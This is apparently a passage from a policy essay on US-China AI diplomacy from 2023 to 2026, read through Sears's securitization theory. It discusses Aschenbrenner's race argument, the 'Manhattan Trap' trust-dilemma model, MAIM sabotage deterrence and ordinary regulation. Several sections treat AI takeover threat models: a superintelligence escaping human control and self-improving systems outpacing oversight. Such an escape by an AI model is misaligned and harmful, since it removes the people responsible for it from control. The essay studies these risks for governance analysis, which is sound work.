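The first AI safety summit fits poorly with the third premise. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, which warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments themselves treated the technology as the threat and people everywhere as those at risk. Russia did not sign. Because the declaration called only for modest measures such as shared research, safety testing and more summits, both powers could accept much of the language of humanity securitization while giving up almost nothing.

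American rhetoric on AI had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Vice President JD Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" who would turn AI into a weapon. The aim was now to protect the nation from foreign rivals, and light regulation was the remedy. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

American policy moved from one narrative towards the other within fifteen months, and the clearest change in that time was an election. This favours Sears, who gave weight to leaders' beliefs, over the realist objection that security talk merely follows the balance of power. A realist could reply that a shrinking lead makes governments nervous, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025. But Trump had promised to scrap Biden's order well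 before then.

The two powers reached one clear agreement in these years. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A machine's mistake could cause a nuclear war, so both nations and everyone else stood to benefit. The agreement is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the theory, since two rivals accepted a limit. Like the missile-defence treaty of 1972, it did not require either side to stop fearing the other. But it was not a treaty and included no inspections, and neither leader had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine.

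China's proposals mix the narratives. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In these texts China speaks on behalf of humanity and names unsafe AI as a threat. It also objects to technological monopolies and to countries that obstruct others' development of AI, which are plainly complaints about American export controls. A government can promote an international body because it fears AI, because it wants chips, or for both reasons. The proposals count against the claim that Beijing speaks only of rivalry, but they don't show that it would give up an advantage.

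The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, fits Sears's argument most closely. It treats the nation as the thing to protect and a competitor getting ahead as the threat. Its remedies include removing regulations and building more data centres. It also asks officials to test frontier models for national security risks, so it does not dismiss every danger from the technology itself.

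### Superintelligence on the agenda, 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and, according to the White House, agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). These measures address the threat that accidents and misunderstandings pose to both countries by giving them a way to talk. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said of AI regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is".

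On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported that month in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"*. The name suggests that the White House now took the technology seriously as a danger, a prize or perhaps both. Clayton's appointment points towards the national narrative, since intelligence agencies exist to protect the country and spend much of their time watching its adversaries. But they also watch for dangers that no foreign government intends, so the appointment alone doesn't show which threat the task force would put first.

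Trump's remarks the next month come close to stating the fourth premise. He had moved some way from calling the danger a hoax, and said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

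Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that same day. The two agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Human involvement could range from a commander weighing each strike to an officer approving hundreds an hour.

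The Shenzhen meeting fits poorly with Sears's account of one narrative defeating the other. Within days, Washington treated military AI as a shared danger and Chinese computing power as a threat. The theory still predicts fairly well where cooperation will stop. The two governments have agreed to talk, to report accidents and to keep humans involved in decisions, but neither has agreed to slow the development of more capable systems.

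Britain asked for more on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This is humanity securitization by a head of government, because it presents humanity as the thing to protect and self-improving AI as the threat. It also proposes a way to avert the threat, which the extinction statement of 2023 did not.

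In Sears's 2021 paper, however, Britain was one of the five states that did not qualify as great powers. His theory implies that the compact will reduce the danger only if Washington and Beijing accept it and abide by it. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), so Britain can't yet offer its own law as an example. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20. If the United States and China accepted independent checks on their most advanced systems while still regarding each other as rivals, that would be the strongest evidence so far against Sears's account of AI.

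## Restraint, racing or ordinary regulation: what should follow

If rivalry keeps great powers from acting on AI, Sears's remedy was for them to exercise restraint together. He wanted states and global institutions to put the restraint and resilience of his 2020 framework into practice, with the most dangerous states bearing the greatest responsibility. This division of responsibility resembles "great power management", the idea that the strongest states have a duty to look after international order in return for their privileges. Sears listed it among the key concepts of his course on great-power politics.

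These are general principles, and Sears left no known design for an AI treaty or agency. He died just before proposals for an "International Atomic Energy Agency for AI" drew wide attention in 2023, and Belfield, in *Nathan Sears*, wondered what he would have contributed to that debate. Restraint could mean a ban on building superintelligence or a single international project to build it slowly, and the two would need very different institutions. Lewis-Jones is similarly broad about nuclear weapons, recommending that great powers repair their relations and move towards "common security", in which states seek safety with their adversaries instead of against them.

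### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

In 2024, Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied Sears's theory to "Situational Awareness", an essay that argued forcefully for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an AI investment firm, had published it that June. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", and he thought the resulting superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance. He therefore argued that the United States had to build it before China, through a government-led effort he called "the Project".

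Aschenbrenner recognized the danger from AI itself, but he thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling superintelligence if they had enough time. He wanted the United States to have a large lead partly to give them that time. The country could spend an extra six months on safety at the critical moment if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months.

Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner's essay was a clear example of national securitization. Aschenbrenner mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. He used "existential" seven times, but only once clearly about the danger of AI to humanity, and three times about a race with China. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, since anyone trying to persuade American officials will talk about national security. Aschenbrenner said he worried most about a scenario in which China or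 another adversary steals an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. This is better evidence of national securitization, because the danger comes from the adversary.

Futerman also accused Aschenbrenner of helping to create the race he described. Governments had not yet committed themselves to a crash programme, and an influential essay could lead them to start one. He also doubted that a government would use its lead to improve safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. A government that had mobilized in the name of survival would have to be persuaded that it was safe to slow down.

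### The case for a moratorium

Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words. Futerman replied that a pause should be easier if Aschenbrenner was right about the cost. If only a huge government programme could build superintelligence, very few states could attempt it, and those that agreed not to would save a great deal of money. No state would have to give up a weapon it already had, as the United States would have under the Baruch Plan. Each side could watch for a secret project, and a shared fear of AI might come to matter more than national rivalries, much as the Cold War had mattered more than many regional ones. Futerman thought this could support either a moratorium or a joint international project.

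The argument about cost has weakened. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way with money from powerful corporations. If companies will pay for superintelligence themselves, discouraging a government programme may not delay it much. Futerman also pointed out that governments had drafted and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year. Those negotiations failed, however.

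Some readers who replied to Futerman still preferred Aschenbrenner's course. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives, but said this did not make the opposite course right. Another asked what was left if neither a pause nor humanity securitization was likely, and suggested working with national security officials, who might have more influence with Republicans. Futerman answered that pessimism about the alternative did not justify national securitization, given how poor its record was.

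Futerman had written that national securitization was dangerous by definition, because it led to macrosecuritization failure, and failure means that the danger remains. In the most useful exchange, a reader objected that a definition can't prove facts about the world. Futerman conceded that he had put it badly and that he could imagine states acting effectively even where macrosecuritization had failed. If so, governments might restrain AI without first agreeing to put humanity ahead of the nation.

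### Why a race could defeat itself

Futerman took up that possibility in *The Manhattan Trap*, a December 2024 paper written with Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research organization. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. They argue that a government with these beliefs should not want a race.

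Since no nation can outlive humanity, Sears thought realists could not easily explain why states leave threats to humanity in place. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may tolerate a danger to humanity to escape a likelier danger to itself. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20 percent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will accept such odds, and contrast them with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

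Katzke and Futerman argue that the race itself adds dangers that should affect the decision whether to race. A superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if it arrived too suddenly for others to catch up and could defeat their nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons to try to keep the war small. It might steal the technology instead, but if American security were good enough to prevent theft, an attack would become more tempting.

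If AI would give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. A system able to overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped, and such rapid progress would leave researchers little time to test their safeguards. Even a system that stayed under control could endanger its own country, because the few people in charge of it would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, which would make a coup easier. An American victory might therefore lead to the end of American democracy, which winning was supposed to protect.

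Katzke and Futerman model the choice between restraint and racing as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their made-up payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it is more than about 11 percent confident that its rival will do the same. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The average payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/9. This helps explain why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

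The answer depends heavily on the payoffs. A realist would probably rate falling under an adversary's power far below 0. If that payoff is −100 and the others stay the same, a state must be about 93 percent confident before it holds back. Aschenbrenner might object to the payoff for racing alone, since he thought a clear lead would leave enough time for safety. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about racing therefore depends on how hard superintelligence would be to control.

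The argument is also weaker if AI spreads gradually through economies and armies, because no country gains a sudden advantage and other states can keep up. Rivals then have less reason to race, but also less reason to accept an unusually demanding treaty.

Checking compliance with such a treaty would be difficult because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states can control AI in general this way, since its civilian and military uses look alike and are spreading everywhere. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see and no economy yet depends on it. They acknowledge that cheaper or more dispersed training could make a superintelligence project easier to hide. More immediately, companies trying to build superintelligence also sell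 general-purpose AI to the public, so inspectors would have to decide when a commercial system had become a forbidden project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to attack a project that threatens them, but they want to base a strategy on this. Their backgrounds span both security narratives. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which treated AI as a contest with China. Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. The three recommend viewing AI "through a national security lens".

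In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject an American Manhattan Project, arguing, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that China would not wait quietly for it to succeed. They propose to rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to disable its project.

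A state would start by spying on a rival's project. If it found something alarming, it could secretly corrupt the training process, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Missile strikes would come later, if at all. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already restrains states to some extent, but that governments must work to keep the standoff stable. They want governments to explain which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, an agreement that would resemble the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The threat of sabotage would also give each side a reason to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a facility is following the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

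MAIM is awkward for Sears's theory because it would produce restraint through national securitization. Each government would still see its rival as the threat and would hold back because the rival could hurt it. But MAIM is probably less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack, which is easy to recognize. Under MAIM, a government must decide in peacetime that a rival's research has gone too far and then strike first. AI progress comes from many training runs, so there may be no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable.

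Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage partly because the victim may mistake it for a technical failure, which reduces the diplomatic damage. But a government that thinks its project failed by accident will try again. To deter it, the saboteur must make clear that it is willing to act, and then any unexplained failure in a data centre could look like an attack.

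### Governing AI as a risk

As an alternative to both emergency narratives, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, the study of twenty-five public statements, recommends managing AI as a risk and, over time, bringing it into normal politics. Managing a risk means taking precautions and building in safety margins, while normal politics involves weighing safety against other benefits and accepting compromises.

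Many proposed AI rules don't depend on treating AI as an emergency. Biden's requirement that developers report on their largest models, for example, resembles what governments already ask of drug companies and aircraft manufacturers. Futerman preferred humanity securitization in the long run but agreed that ordinary politics could deliver some useful measures, such as better protection of model weights. According to the study, however, a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. A moratorium might require such powers.

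The study does not reject securitization in every case. It suggests that national securitization can be a first step towards cooperation, because one government can act more easily than many. The United States gave up its biological weapons for national reasons before it joined the convention against them, although the secret Soviet programme shows that the cooperation meant to follow can fail. The study also finds drawbacks in treating AI as a risk and, like Hobson and Corry, warns that risk management can make insecurity seem permanent.

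People can be concerned for humanity without demanding emergency powers. The study cites statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, that warned of catastrophic risks to humanity but called for research and careful international governance. Sears linked humanity's survival to extraordinary action, while these scientists hoped to protect it largely by more familiar means.

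The best argument for emergency action is that ordinary regulation may be too slow. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but nobody could learn from a disaster that left no survivors. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that if AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, they could fit a decade of progress into a year. If regulators then spent several years agreeing on a rule, the systems it covered might no longer be in use.

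But emergency politics can also justify counterproductive policies, as Belfield feared. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to expect such a race would make the United States less safe.

People who speak for humanity may still propose force. Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium and wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a strike would be meant to protect everyone, but the country attacked might see only an act of war. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the effects of securitization depend less on whose survival is at stake than on which threat governments name and what they do about it. That seems right, so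 Sears's distinction between humanity and the nation is not enough to determine which AI policies are safe.

### Trust, verification and time

Racing requires little trust in foreign governments but a great deal in one's own, because Aschenbrenner's plan works only if American officials keep a long lead and then agree to give up some of it to work on safety. They would not have to verify a treaty, but they would need good intelligence about how far behind China was. If they overestimated China's progress, they might never feel able to slow down.

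A moratorium or joint project needs some trust between rivals, though how much depends on what each thinks it would lose if the other cheated. Futerman's original version also needs governments to see AI as a shared enemy. Katzke and Futerman require only that each government fear the race more than it wants to win it. In either case, inspectors must be able to find large projects, and negotiators must finish before someone builds a superintelligence. Governments could gain time with a temporary pause, but they would need a way to verify it too.

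MAIM can work between governments that distrust each other's intentions, provided that each believes the other will act rationally and limit its sabotage. It also needs very good intelligence, because a state that cannot tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre may attack the wrong one or act too late. If AI systems began to improve themselves within weeks, governments might have almost no time to notice and decide what to do.

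Ordinary regulation can start without a foreign agreement, and it is the easiest of these approaches to correct when governments get something wrong. It depends on companies reporting honestly and on officials being able to check the reports. But it needs the most time, and domestic rules cannot stop another country from building a dangerous system. If dangerous AI is many years away, governments can begin with rules at home and negotiate stricter limits as they learn more. If it is only a few years away, they would have to negotiate those limits now, while they still disagree about how dangerous AI is.
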